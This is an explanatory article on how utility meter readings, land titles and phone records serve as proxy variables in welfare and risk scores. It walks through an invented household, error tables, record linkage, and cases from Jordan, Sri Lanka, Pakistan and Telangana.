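# Utility, land and phone records as proxy variables in risk scores of individuals

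## Proxy variables and the records they come from

A proxy variable is a recorded quantity that stands in for something the person using it cannot observe. Monthly electricity use can stand in for a family's standard of living, land registered in a person's name for their wealth, and their pattern of phone calls for whether they will repay a loan. Governments, police forces, utilities and lenders use proxy variables to make decisions about individuals. Most of these quantities come from records kept for other purposes, usually to bill customers or establish who owns land.

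Welfare ministries and aid agencies use proxies to choose who gets cash, food or subsidised power. Police, tax offices and utilities use them to look for wrongdoing. Power Line's *Smart Insights* (2025), for example, describes how electricity companies run software over meter data to pick out abnormal use. Lenders use proxies to judge applicants who have no credit history. In lending, "proxy" can also mean a stand-in for a legally protected trait, as when a bank refuses loans by postcode and so by race. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) discusses this second meaning. A single variable can be a proxy in both senses; a postcode, for example, may track both repayment and race.

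### An example household

In an invented household, Salma sells cooked food and cold drinks from a stall, and her husband finds day work on building sites. Their three children and Salma's mother live with them. No employer reports their wages and they file no tax return. The government wants to pay a monthly benefit to people who each live on less than 100 units of local currency a month.

The scorer wants to know whether these six people fall below that line. Social scientists call a hidden attribute like this an unobservable construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers cannot measure directly and so infer from things they can observe, such as income. Each inference requires an assumption about how the two are related, for example that income and status are identical. Income is also hard to measure. The paper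 describes a benefits system that counted two monthly wages as one month's pay because both paydays fell within the same window.

The reference measure is the best available direct measurement of the hidden attribute. For Salma it would be a household survey, in which an interviewer adds up everything the family ate, bought and paid for in the past month. The total is 540, or 90 per person, which makes the household poor by the government's line. The survey has errors too, since Salma will forget some purchases. In other fields the reference measure is even weaker. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that the outcome on which developers train a model is often itself a proxy. Someone who wants to predict crime usually has only arrest records, and a lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to.

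The government will not interview everybody, so an official looks up the electricity account of Salma's household and finds that it used 210 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in March. That figure is the proxy variable. If the official combines it with other facts into an estimate of 86 per person, the estimate is a risk score, which is a number or rank that an organisation computes from records and uses to decide how to treat a person or household. The term covers scores for aid as well as scores for suspicion. The threshold is the value at which the decision changes, and it can apply to either the proxy variable or the score. Salma's household loses the benefit if the rule excludes anyone above 200 kWh, but qualifies if the rule accepts anyone with a score below 100.

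### Why scorers reuse other people's records

In a rich country, the official could check Salma's income against tax records. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2017) explain in *Reaching Poor People* that this stops working where many households farm or work informally. Grosh, Leite and colleagues (2022) roughly rank the options in *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book on how governments choose beneficiaries. A means test, which checks declared income and assets against independent sources, comes first wherever a state can run one. Next comes a hybrid, which verifies part of the income and estimates the rest. Where informal work is the norm, governments mostly estimate living standards from visible characteristics, ask the community, or combine these methods.

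A survey of every household would cost too much, and its results would become outdated. Grosh and colleagues report that in many countries at least as many people are temporarily poor as permanently poor, so information from a visit three years ago may no longer match a family's circumstances. *Exclusion by design*, an International Labour Office paper that opposes the use of estimated living standards, lists infrequent surveys among the method's main faults.

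The electricity company already reads Salma's meter, and many governments have a database that could store the reading. By 2024, 62 countries ran social registries, which are household databases shared by several welfare programmes, and these covered 1.1 billion people, according to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025). Many began as lists that officials updated infrequently, and some governments now link them to identity systems and other databases. Grosh and colleagues include registers of land, vehicles and payments for government services among those that help in judging a household's welfare.

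Utility, land and phone records are cheap and recent, but the scorer did not decide what goes into them. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) cites the reuse of data left over from other systems as a case where people easily forget that they are measuring anything.

### How each record comes about

An electricity meter counts the kilowatt-hours (kWh) that pass through it; one kWh runs a 1,000-watt heater for an hour. The supplier subtracts the previous reading from the current one, a calculation that CPAG's *Reading your meter* also teaches householders to do. If Salma's meter stood at 14,310 at the end of February and 14,520 at the end of March, her household used 210 kWh in March. The supplier multiplies this by the tariff, adds fixed charges and any debt, and sends a bill. Water companies do the same with cubic metres.

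Utilities keep these records to get paid, and an approximate figure is good enough for that. According to ESB Networks' *Meter reading* page, the meter reader leaves a card when nobody is at home, and if the customer does not reply within a day, the next bill may be based on an estimate. Citizens Advice's *How to read your gas or electricity meter* warns that estimated bills can be too high or too low. The next real reading corrects the amount charged, but it can make a score wrong. Suppose the February figure of 14,310 was an estimate and the meter really stood at 14,360. Then the household used 160 kWh in March, and the other 50 kWh on the March bill were used in an earlier month. Salma ends up paying for what she used over the two bills, but an official who applies a 200 kWh limit to March alone will turn her away because that bill shows 210 kWh.

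A smart meter records electricity use at short, fixed intervals and sends in the readings automatically. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How many smart meters are installed in the United States* counts meters that record at least hourly, and reports about 119 million in 2022, or 72% of all American electricity meters. India had 65 million by April 2026 against a target of 250 million by March 2028, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's 25 Crore Smart Meter Dream Hits A Deadline Crunch* (2026). British smart meters can record every half hour, and Ofgem's *Data protection impact assessment* (2018) explains that the regulator wanted this data for settlement, the reconciling of the power each supplier bought with the power its customers used. When readings are only occasional, the industry has to use standard profiles to estimate how each customer's use varies over the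 day. A meter recording half-hourly produces 48 figures on an ordinary day and 50 when the clocks go back, though *Falsehoods this programmer believed about half-hourly energy data* (2025) cautions that some of the figures a supplier provides may be estimates. Half-hourly readings can also show when people get up, when the house is empty and which appliances they own, none of which appears on a monthly bill.

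A land title record begins when someone reports an event such as a sale, an inheritance or a state grant to a registrar, who enters the owner's name and the plot's location, boundaries and usually its area. Titles exist to settle ownership disputes and to let owners sell or mortgage their land. The register changes only when someone reports a change and pays the fee, so a plot can stay in a dead owner's name for decades. Salma's husband is still the registered owner of a plot in his home village that he sold ten years ago, because the handwritten sale document never reached the registry.

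Call detail records are an operator's log of who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, without the content. According to *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (Jacques 2018), the operator's system checks a caller's identity and airtime balance before connecting the call. For billing, it then stores the two SIM numbers, the time, the length of the call in seconds and the towers used, though most operators log only the tower where the call began. Operators also record text messages and data sessions, and they follow no standard format. A phone that is on but idle generates no record, so a person who seldom calls can appear to seldom move. Locations are also imprecise, because a tower may cover a few hundred metres in a city and much more in the countryside. A SIM does not always correspond to one person. Jacques gives 7.4 billion subscriptions worldwide in 2016 for about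 4.7 billion subscribers, while in many poorer countries a whole family shares one handset.

### From hidden attribute to decision

Five links connect the family's poverty to the official's decision, and any of them can break.

- From the hidden attribute to behaviour: poor families tend to use less power, but Salma's old refrigerator, which chills the drinks she sells, pushes her consumption up to that of a better-off home.
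- From behaviour to the record: an estimated reading shifts 50 kWh into the wrong month, and an illegal connection leaves no reading at all.
- From the record to the person: record linkage, which means deciding which records in different databases belong to the same person or household, can attach a namesake's land to Salma's husband, or charge one family with the power that two families draw through a shared meter.
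- From the person to the score: a formula gives the same number to every household with the same recorded characteristics, even if one of them lost its only wage last week.
- From the score to the decision: officials may set the threshold to fit the budget, or treat an estimate as a finding.

Errors in the original records are hard to detect later, because an official looking at a finished score cannot tell whether the family still owns a plot or has sold it. The score also describes only the household. Brown and colleagues found, in nutrition data from 30 African countries, that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest fifth of households, so a correct judgement about a household can still miss people in it who are undernourished.

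### Rules, formulas and trained models

The simplest way to get from records to a decision is a fixed rule, such as denying a benefit to any household that uses more than 200 kWh. Anyone can understand and check this rule, but it ignores how many people share the power. Salma's household of six uses 210 kWh, or 35 kWh per person, and loses the benefit, while a man living alone who uses 190 kWh keeps it.

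A weighted formula brings in several characteristics at once. The main example is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's living standard from observable characteristics in place of verified income. Statisticians start from a national sample survey that measured both consumption and a short list of things an official can easily see: the size of the household, what the dwelling is made of, whether the family owns a radio or a phone. They work out how strongly each item goes with consumption and turn those relations into weights. Officials then collect the same items from everyone who applies, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. In the version that Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, describe as widely used, the statisticians fit a regression, a method that picks the weights bringing the estimates closest to the survey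 figures, and they predict the logarithm of consumption, so that each weight acts roughly as a percentage. A made-up formula in plain currency shows the mechanics:

estimated consumption per person = 80 + 0.2 × kWh − 6 × household members + 30 if anyone in the household owns land

With no land, Salma's household scores 80 + 42 − 36 = 86. That is close to the survey's 90 and below the cutoff of 100, so the family gets the benefit. If the village plot is counted, the score rises to 116 and the family does not qualify.

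*Beyond the World Bank* (2024), a critical account by the Bretton Woods Project, reports that more than 50 countries have social registries and that most of those use proxy means testing. Supporters value a replicable procedure in places where politicians used to hand out benefits. Critics object that people cannot understand the procedure and that error is built in, and the evidence supports the second objection. The listed characteristics account for only part of what a family consumes, which pulls estimates towards the middle. Brown and colleagues found that, for the poorest fifth of households in their African data, estimates were between 50% and 100% above actual consumption.

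Software builds a trained model from households whose reference measure is known, without anyone choosing the form of the formula in advance. The resulting rules might give high consumption less weight when six people share it, or treat use at three in the morning as a sign of a refrigerator rather than of comfort. Grosh and colleagues are unsure how much this extra complexity improves the choice of beneficiaries, and more confident that recent data work better than old data. Whichever method the government picks, it uses the same 210 kWh and the same entry in the land register, and training on those records cannot show that the husband sold the plot.

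### Counting the errors

Suppose the government scores 100 households in Salma's district, selects 25 of them for the benefit, and then surveys all 100 to see how well it chose.

| | Poor by the survey | Not poor by the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Not selected | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Exclusion error is the share of people entitled to a benefit whom the score leaves out, here 15 of the 30 poor households, or 50%. Inclusion error is the share of those selected who are not entitled, here 10 of 25, or 40%. Precision, which Grosh and colleagues call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the hidden attribute, here 15 of 25, or 60%. In a table like this one, precision and inclusion error add up to 100%.

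The score selected 10 households that are not poor. These are false positives, meaning they were flagged as having the hidden attribute but do not have it. In an aid programme, they receive money meant for someone else. If the score flagged suspected electricity theft instead, the 10 false positives would be innocent households facing inspection.

Writers divide by different totals. In *Reaching Poor People*, Brown and colleagues describe their figure as the share of non-poor households that the test counts as poor. In the table, that share would be 10 of 70, or 14%, while the inclusion error from the same decisions is 40%.

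The size of the programme matters as much as the quality of the score. With 25 places for 30 poor households, a perfect score would still leave out five, an exclusion error of 17%. If the government paid all 100 households in the example instead, exclusion error would fall to zero but inclusion error would rise to 70%. Grosh and colleagues describe a programme that covers a fifth of the population in a country where two-fifths are poor. Its exclusion error cannot fall below 50%, however well officials choose.

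## What electricity and water use say about poverty

Officials who score people on electricity use must first decide which kind of poverty they want to find. A family may spend little, earn little or own little, and electricity use tracks these unevenly. A refrigerator runs whether or not anyone in the family found work this week, so the family's electricity use reflects what it bought in past years more than what it earned this month. This does little harm in a programme for the long-term poor, but in one for families who have just lost a wage, electricity use may fall too late to identify them. Human Rights Watch's *In Sri Lanka, Chaotic Social Security Reform Denies People's Rights* (2023) describes a cleaner near Colombo who lost her job in 2022 and later earned about half her old wage. The electricity company cut off her power in mid-2023, after which her meter would have recorded no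 use.

### What moves a meter

Income affects electricity use mostly through appliances. A family with more money runs its appliances for longer and buys new ones. *Mapping urban living standards and economic activity in developing countries* (Agyemang, Memon and Fox, 2023) estimates the monthly use of typical appliances in urban Pakistan: 127 kWh for an air conditioner running eight hours a day, 73 for a refrigerator, 31 for a washing machine, 22 for a fan and 11 for a television. Refrigerators, washing machines and televisions are the most common appliances in the poorest homes, while ownership of the others rises noticeably only above the poorest 60% of households. Among the poorer half, much of the difference in electricity use therefore probably depends on whether a home has a refrigerator.

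Electricity use also depends on the condition of a home's appliances. Gupta, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating energy inefficiency in energy-poor households in India*, surveyed low-income homes in Mumbai, some in slums and some in the blocks that rehouse slum residents. They estimated the least electricity each home could have used given its residents and appliances, and counted the rest as inefficiency. Inefficiency averaged about 17% of consumption in the blocks and 9% in the slums. Poor families often have old or second-hand appliances but leave the cooling off to save money, so the same home can use extra electricity for its refrigerator and too little for its fan. Larger households used more in the blocks, but in the slums family size made no clear difference, and consumption depended instead on how many members worked.

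The newspaper Dawn reported in 2016 on a World Bank study that found rich and poor Pakistanis alike use more electricity in summer. The poorest households then move into higher price bands, and in winter many richer ones drop into the bands meant for the poor. A poorly insulated flat also needs more energy to reach the same temperature, but this shows on the electricity meter only if the household heats or cools with electricity.

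A meter can record more or less electricity than one household uses. The Philippine Institute for Development Studies' *Electricity subsidies remain vital but better targeting is needed* warns that poor families who share a meter can look like one heavy user. *Pushing on a String?* (Burgess and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a census of 2,500 rural households in north-western Pakistan, 30% of those with a meter also had an illegal connection, and some ran different appliances on different meters.

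Hours of supply limit how much electricity a family can use, however much money it has. The 22 kWh for a fan assumes ten hours a day, so if power cuts take away five of them, the fan uses 11 kWh. Prices also hold use down. Under the Sri Lankan tariff that applied from 2014, a household that stayed within 60 kWh paid between 2.50 and 4.80 rupees per kWh, while one that went over paid 7.85 for each of the first 60. A reading of 58 kWh may therefore come from a poor family or from one that limits its use to avoid the higher rate.

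Illness can outweigh all of this. An oxygen concentrator that draws 300 watts day and night adds 216 kWh a month, more than Salma's whole household uses.

Water readings depend less on appliances and more on people, since everyone drinks, washes and flushes. They tend to follow the number of residents more closely than income, at least where households don't water gardens. A leak can outweigh the effect of either. A pipe that loses half a litre a minute wastes about 22 cubic metres a month, while six people using 80 litres a day each need about 14. Low readings are just as ambiguous, because water from a tanker, a well or a neighbour never passes through the meter. In Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), a report on Jordan's cash benefits, villagers describe driving down to the valley to collect water.

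### Total use and use per person

Suppose Salma's neighbour Amina is a widow who lives alone on 70 a month. Pakistani appliance figures give a plausible breakdown of both homes' electricity use, in which Salma's old refrigerator uses a third more than a typical one.

| Monthly kWh | Salma's household | Amina |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | 97 | 73 |
| Two fans | 44 | 0 |
| Washing machine | 31 | 0 |
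| Iron | 15 | 0 |
| Television | 11 | 11 |
| Lights | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 210 | 90 |
| People | 6 | 1 |
| kWh per person | 35 | 90 |
| Spending per person, by survey | 90 | 70 |

Salma's household uses more electricity in total, but Amina's uses more than twice as much per person. Amina is poorer according to the survey, so total use is the better guide here. For the man who lives alone on 190 kWh, use per person would be the better guide if he is comfortably off.

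Per-person and total household consumption give different estimates of poverty because some uses grow with household size and others do not. A refrigerator uses about the same power for one person as for six, so dividing by household size makes a six-person household look poorer than it is. Total consumption makes the same household look richer than it is, because six people need more washing than one.

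A compromise is to divide kWh by the number of people raised to some power *a*. With *a* = 0 this is total use, and with *a* = 1 it is use per person. Salma's household ranks above Amina when 210 / 6^*a* is greater than 90, which is when *a* is below 0.47. At the common choice of 0.5, the square root, the figures are 86 for Salma and 90 for Amina, so Amina ranks higher. Meter readings alone can't determine the right value of *a*, but a survey can if it measures how much more electricity six people use than one person at the same standard of living.

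The made-up weighted formula that gave Salma's household a score of 86 gives Amina 92, so it also ranks them in the wrong order. Both scores are under the cutoff of 100, so both would get the benefit, but a programme with only one place left would give it to Salma.

### Jordan's Takaful

Takaful, a monthly cash benefit that Jordan launched in 2019 with World Bank support, is the best-documented case of a government using utility readings to rank the poor. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for universal benefits rather than targeted ones, investigated it through 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, including 45 with people who had applied for aid.

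Applicants enter their electricity and water meter numbers, among other details, in an online form. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, uses these numbers to get consumption figures from the utilities. To screen applicants, it first checks government databases to see whether the household qualifies, for example whether the applicant is a citizen and the family falls below the official poverty line. It then estimates the income and wealth of the remaining households from 57 weighted indicators covering spending, housing, health, education, property, family size and region. If an applicant declared an income higher than the estimate, the Fund uses the declared figure instead.

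The government says the method sorts households into ten layers of a hundred sub-layers each, giving 1,000 steps from poorest to least poor. The Fund enrols the poorest first and moves up until the places run out. Over 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so at least two in three could not get one.

A large electricity or water bill may count twice in this ranking. Consumption is one of several sub-indicators under housing characteristics, and higher use can move a family down the list. The bills also feed into the income estimate as living expenses that the Fund can verify.

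Human Rights Watch objected that a poor family may use more electricity because it is poor. It cited a 2020 study of Amman in which almost 75% of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in poorly insulated apartments. Nearly everyone its researchers asked about electricity reported using 500 to 600 kWh a month, compared with a national median of 300. Old appliances may also raise consumption, and according to the government, fewer than 4% of the poorest tenth can afford equipment such as solar water heaters.

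This evidence shows that the assumption can fail for particular families, but not how often. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the insulation study did not compare consumption in poorer and richer homes. *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, goes too far when it infers from the insulation figure that poorer Jordanian households in many cases use more. A table of electricity use by level of household spending would answer the question, and Jordan's 2017–2018 household survey could probably supply one. Human Rights Watch has asked the government to publish the data.

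The ranking also depends on who counts as a member of the household. The Fund counts only Jordanians, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship on to their children. A Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children therefore counts as a household of one, although five people use the water and electricity. If the formula relates consumption to family size, her household's use will look very high for its size.

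The finding that damages the data most is that limits on declared expenses can lead applicants to understate them. Applicants, and shop workers who fill in forms for them, said the website rejected any application in which living costs exceeded income. The Fund disputed this and said that expenses may exceed income by about 20%. It had introduced the limit after an audit found applicants declaring no income and high costs. Abdelhameed, who earns 250 dinars a month in an Amman coffee shop and spends about 460, would have to understate his expenses under either version of the rule, since the Fund's would let him declare only 300. He lowered them to match his income.

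Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had understated their expenses or inflated their income to get the form through. Ibrahim, who had lost his job, entered an income of 300 dinars that he did not have. This could have lost him his place, since a declared income replaces a lower estimate. A family can also understate what it spends on food, but not its electricity bill, which the Fund can look up. The utility figures therefore stay accurate while the other figures, which might have shown that debt or help from relatives explained a high bill, become false.

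In its reply, the Fund said that only a car under five years old or a business with at least 3,000 dinars of capital is enough on its own to exclude a family. It described electricity and water use as a sub-indicator within housing. Even as a sub-indicator with a small weight, it can decide the outcome for families near the cutoff, because there are three applicants for each place. Outsiders can't tell how small the weight is because the Fund refused to publish the indicators and weights, calling them internal and "constantly changing".

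The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in Jordan and said that information systems do not replace contact between institutions and people. The Bank was helping to refine the formula and planned to release an evaluation in July 2023. According to the government, a World Bank simulation on survey data had found that the method estimates household poverty well. A simulation of this sort is the right kind of test, but the government's statement included no error rates, and a good result for all 57 indicators together would not show that the electricity reading helps.

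### Sri Lanka's 60 kWh rule

The strongest figures in favour of the proxy come from Sri Lanka. During the 2022 economic crisis, *Targeting Assistance* (Gunewardena and Siyambalapitiya, 2022) proposed paying benefits to every household that uses 60 kWh a month or less. Using the 2016 national survey of over 20,000 households, they sorted people into tenths by consumption per person and counted how many in each tenth would qualify. The rule reached 81% of the poorest tenth, while the existing programme, Samurdhi, reached 40%. The share who qualified fell with each richer tenth, from 69% in the second to 49% in the fifth and 19% in the richest.

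Almost every home in Sri Lanka is on the grid, so the government would have needed no new data to assess households by their electricity use. The Institute of Development Studies' *Electricity and eligibility* adds that the records are digital, verifiable and constantly updated. Meter readings also don't depend on political connections, whereas critics blamed the errors in Samurdhi, the country's welfare programme, largely on patronage.

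The headline comparison overstates electricity's advantage, though, because the 60 kWh rule would cover 48% of the population, while Samurdhi covered 19%. A lottery that paid 48% of people would reach 48% of the poorest tenth, so the rule does 1.7 times as well as chance. Samurdhi did 2.1 times as well. When Gunewardena and Siyambalapitiya also required a young child or an elderly person in the home, the rule's coverage fell to 19%, and it reached 47% of the poorest tenth, against Samurdhi's 40%. This comparison is fair because coverage is equal, but the rule no longer relies on electricity alone. It also let in 4% of the richest tenth, against Samurdhi's 2%.

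The note also incorrectly states that the 60 kWh rule would reach 74% of the poorest 60% of the population, but its results for those six tenths average 61%.

Because the survey had no meter readings, the analysis counted a household as using 60 kWh or less if it reported an electricity bill of 565.30 rupees or less. This works for a family with its own meter. But a family that pays a neighbour 400 rupees towards a joint bill counts as a light user in the survey, while a utility applying the rule would measure both families' consumption on one meter and reject both. The real rule might therefore have excluded more poor people than the estimate suggests. The survey data were also six years old by the time of the proposal and predated the crisis the proposal was meant to address.

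Even with these limits, the steady fall from 81% to 19% is hard to explain unless electricity use follows living standards in Sri Lanka. That is a decent argument for using electricity data to cover half a population quickly in an emergency, but a much weaker one for using it to find the very poorest.

### Two readings of the Pakistani evidence

Researchers disagree about how well electricity use reflects living standards in Pakistan. Agyemang and colleagues call electricity an "excellent proxy" for living standards. *Residential electricity subsidies in Pakistan*, a World Bank study by Walker, Canpolat and colleagues that Dawn reported on, found only a weak link between recorded use and welfare.

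In two national surveys of urban households, one with 15,934 households and the other with 8,805, Agyemang and colleagues found that the correlation between a household's electricity use and its spending per person was 0.5 in 2015–16 and 0.4 in 2018–19. If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.5 means that when you pick two households at random, the one that uses more electricity also spends more per person 67% of the time. At 0.4 the figure is 63%, and with no correlation it would be 50%. Salma's family lives below the poverty line, but its 210 kWh would have placed it in the fifth decile of urban households by electricity use in 2018–19, close to the middle.

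To map neighbourhoods in Karachi, Agyemang and colleagues took readings from about two million meters and used the median for each square of a grid over the city. Over hundreds of homes, differences such as one family's old refrigerator and another's broken fan largely cancel out, and the map correctly shows the wealthy district of Clifton as well off. Those differences don't cancel out in a decision about one family. Agyemang and colleagues say the data suit rough estimates for areas, and they list shared meters, illegal connections and unknown family size among the data's faults. The study's correlations may also be a little low, because the surveys asked about a single month's bill and reached some districts only in certain seasons.

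Walker and colleagues evaluated a subsidy that depends on each household's meter reading and found that the richest fifth received on average 40% more of it than the poorest fifth. Some of the gap arises because the state pays the subsidy per unit, so a home that uses more subsidised units receives more money. The rest arises because metered use is a weak indicator of poverty. Business Recorder's *Price-based subsidy fails to protect low, middle-income Pakistanis* gives the paper's two possible explanations for this: rich and poor households use similar amounts, or the meters do not capture what people really use. The paper recommended that the government use its poverty registry instead of meter readings.

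According to the International Growth Centre's *Leveraging energy data for better residential energy subsidy targeting*, that registry covers 87% of Pakistanis but loses precision over time and costs a lot to update. The Centre's project set out to provide the missing evidence by testing whether monthly energy records could serve as a frequent measure of household consumption. Neither its description nor that of a companion project, *Reinventing Pakistan's welfare state*, reports a result.

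Governments still use low electricity consumption to decide who gets help. Punjab's free solar panel scheme, which Ahmad and colleagues are studying in *Evaluating the Impact of Free Solar Panel Installations on Grid-Connected, Low-Income, Households* (2025), selects 100,000 homes with a history of using less than 200 kWh a month. But *A proposal to base household electricity rates on income instead of usage* (Profit, 2026) describes a plan to stop using consumption as the test for cheap power, partly because homes with solar panels and batteries can keep their grid use under 200 units.

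Better data now exist for Sri Lanka. *Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) links the monthly meter readings of 4,063 households to up to three rounds of interviews about residents, rooms, appliances and income. Researchers can therefore compare households of the same size in the same kind of house, without guessing kWh from a remembered bill. The sample comes from one company on the western coast, and the interviews did not fully record household spending, so income would have to serve as the reference measure of poverty. Only about a fifth of the intended 15-minute readings are present. At publication, no peer-reviewed study had used the data.

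### Checks before using the signal

A correlation across a country can come almost entirely from differences between places. An invented survey might cover 200 households, half in city flats and half in village houses.

| | Households | Poor | Mean kWh, poor | Mean kWh, not poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City flats | 100 | 20 | 260 | 270 | 10 |
| Village houses | 100 | 60 | 95 | 105 | 10 |
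| All | 200 | 80 | 136 | 215 | 79 |

Poor homes use 79 kWh less than other homes overall, but only 10 kWh less within the city and 10 kWh less within the villages. Electricity use therefore mostly reflects where a family lives, which the government already knows from the address. A 200 kWh limit would accept most villagers, poor or not, and reject most of the city's poor.

The scorer should first compute the correlation between the electricity or water reading and the reference measure of poverty separately by household size, region and type of housing. If the correlation persists in each group, the reading adds information about individual families. If it nearly disappears in one, such as single people or tenants in old flats, the scorer should leave the reading out for that group or give it less weight.

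Correlations measured in small groups can be misleading. If the true correlation is 0.4, the correlation measured in a group of 30 households can easily fall anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.66 by chance. A scorer who wants to know how the signal works for large families in one province has to interview enough of them.

The survey and the decision should fall in the same season, or the scorer should use a full year of readings. If the survey's measure of family spending includes the electricity bill, kWh will correlate somewhat with spending even if it is unrelated to the rest of the budget. Subtracting the bill from total spending before comparing the two fixes this.

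The last check concerns the individual case. Police forces tend to attribute unusually high electricity use to crime, and benefit agencies tend to attribute unusually low water use to an empty home. For a poverty score, the other possible explanations are more ordinary.

| Reading | What else could cause it | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| High | Several families on one meter | Count the people at the address |
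| High | Old appliances or poor insulation | Visit, or check the building's age |
| High | Illness or disability | Ask the household |
| High | A business run from home, such as Salma's drinks | Ask the household |
| High | Hot or cold season | Compare the same month last year |
| High | Water leak | Look for water use that never stops at night |
| Low | One person living alone | Check the number of residents |
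| Low | Power cuts or rationed water | Use the utility's supply logs |
| Low | A second meter or an illegal connection | Match meters to addresses, or inspect |
| Low | Solar panels, or water from a well or tanker | Ask, or check installation records |
| Low | The company cut off supply over unpaid bills | Check the account's status |
| Low | Effort to stay under a price band, or under the benefit's own limit | Look for many homes just below the line |

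Disconnection can also distort a risk score, even though it usually points to poverty. A meter reads zero both when a household has no supply and when nobody lives there, so a system that discards zeros as faulty records will drop some of the poorest people before it scores anyone. Agyemang and colleagues removed 34,246 Karachi meters with readings between 0 and 1 as probably unoccupied homes. That is reasonable for a map, but a welfare office would have to find out who, if anyone, lived there.

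## Matching meters, land titles and phone numbers to the right person

A meter reading can look odd because the meter belongs to somebody else. Before interpreting any record, the scorer has to check that it is correct and that it concerns the applicant. Both checks are difficult because the utility, the land registry and the phone company each record names and addresses in their own way, for their own customers.

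### How record linkage works

When registers share no identity number, software has to use names, addresses and dates of birth to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International describes the usual stages of this matching in a technical explainer on a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana.

Suppose the government refuses its benefit to anyone who owns a car, and wants to know whether Salma's husband, Karim Hassan, owns one. In his district, 10,000 men have applied, and the vehicle register lists 20,000 car owners.

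The software first cleans the names. It removes titles and punctuation, puts first and family names in the same order and replaces variant spellings with a single one, so that "HASSAN, Kareem" and "Mr Karim Hassan" both become "karim hassan". This helps match one person's records when clerks have spelled the name differently, but it also gives some different people the same name.

Comparing every applicant with every car owner would take 200 million comparisons in this one district. To save time, the software compares only records that agree on something, such as the first letter of the family name. Engineers call this step blocking. If a clerk typed Karim's first name in the family-name box, his two records land in different blocks and the software never compares them.

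The software then computes a similarity score. One widely used method gives each field points according to how much more often it agrees for two records of one person than for records of two strangers. Suppose a man's name agrees 95% of the time when both records are his, and 40 of the 20,000 car owners, or 0.2%, share Karim's name. Agreement on the name is then 475 times as likely if the record is his. Year of birth also agrees 95% of the time for the same man but only one time in 40 for strangers, so agreement is 38 times as likely. The software takes base-2 logarithms so that it can add these figures instead of multiplying them, which gives 8.9 points for the name and 5.2 for the year, or 14.1 in total. A man whose name is shared by only one car owner in 50,000 would get 15.5 points for the name and 20.8 in total.

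The cut-off is the score at which the software treats two records as one person. If 2% of applicants own a car, the chance that one of the 20,000 records is Karim's is 1 in 50, and the chance that any particular record is his is one in a million. A score of 20 multiplies the odds by about a million, so a match at 20 has about a 50% chance of being right. Karim's 14.1 gives a chance of about 2% that the car is his, and the 20.8 for the man with the rare name gives about 64%. A government that wanted to be 95% sure would need a cut-off of about 24, which neither man reaches unless another field, such as the phone number, also agrees.

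Adding up points assumes that chance matches in different fields are independent. This assumption fails for relatives. Cousins with the same name may live in the same street, and the software would count the name and the address as separate evidence.

Finally, the software groups the pairs it has accepted into one profile per person. One wrong match can add several wrong records to a profile. If the software links Karim to a namesake's car, and the car to the namesake's shop and house, all three end up in Karim's profile.

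### Common names and large families

A cruder program might accept every pair of records with the same name and year of birth. The table shows what would happen in Karim's district if 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants had common names like his.

| | Common names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Car owners who share an applicant's name | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| Car owners who share his name and year of birth, on average | 1 | 0.01 |
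| Applicants who own a car | 20 | 180 |
| Applicants without a car whom the program matches to one | 620 | 90 |

Even if the program finds all 200 real car owners, its precision is only 22%, because it flags 910 men. Men with common names make up a tenth of the applicants but 87% of the false positives, regardless of their honesty or wealth.

Welfare rules usually apply to whole families, so a wrong match for any one member can end the benefit for everyone. Suppose the government checks the three adults in Salma's household against registers of cars, property, businesses and public employees. If each of these 12 checks has a 1% chance of producing a wrong match, the household has an 11% chance of at least one. If that happened, all six people would lose the benefit, including three children who appear in none of the registers.

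### Telangana's Samagra Vedika

Telangana, an Indian state of more than 30 million people, used record linkage to decide who may buy subsidised grain. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation also published by Al Jazeera. The state gives a food security card, or ration card, to the oldest woman in a family that earns less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. A family does not qualify if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, or if a member has a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility through visits and documents.

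Posidex Technologies, a private company, developed Samagra Vedika. The Hyderabad police first used it in 2016 to profile people of interest. The state tried it on ration cards the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The system joins as many as 30 databases. According to Amnesty International, these cover pensions, houses and land, electricity and water connections, ration cards and vehicles, and the government had over 380 million individual records for developing the system. The software appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names, though only names and addresses occur in every database. When it matches a family closely enough to a record that breaks a rule, it marks the family ineligible. Officials could overrule it only by giving reasons and evidence.

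Samagra Vedika wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, to Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. The state had cancelled the ration card of Syed Ali's wife, Bismillah Bee, in 2016. Officials left her renewal application undecided for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because of the car. Her husband was dying of cancer at the time. A local charity, ASEEM, helped her find the car's registration number and trace its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong but rejected her again, incorrectly claiming that the family earned too much. In January 2024 she still had no card. The false match explains the 2021 refusal, but it's less clear why the state cancelled her card in 2016.

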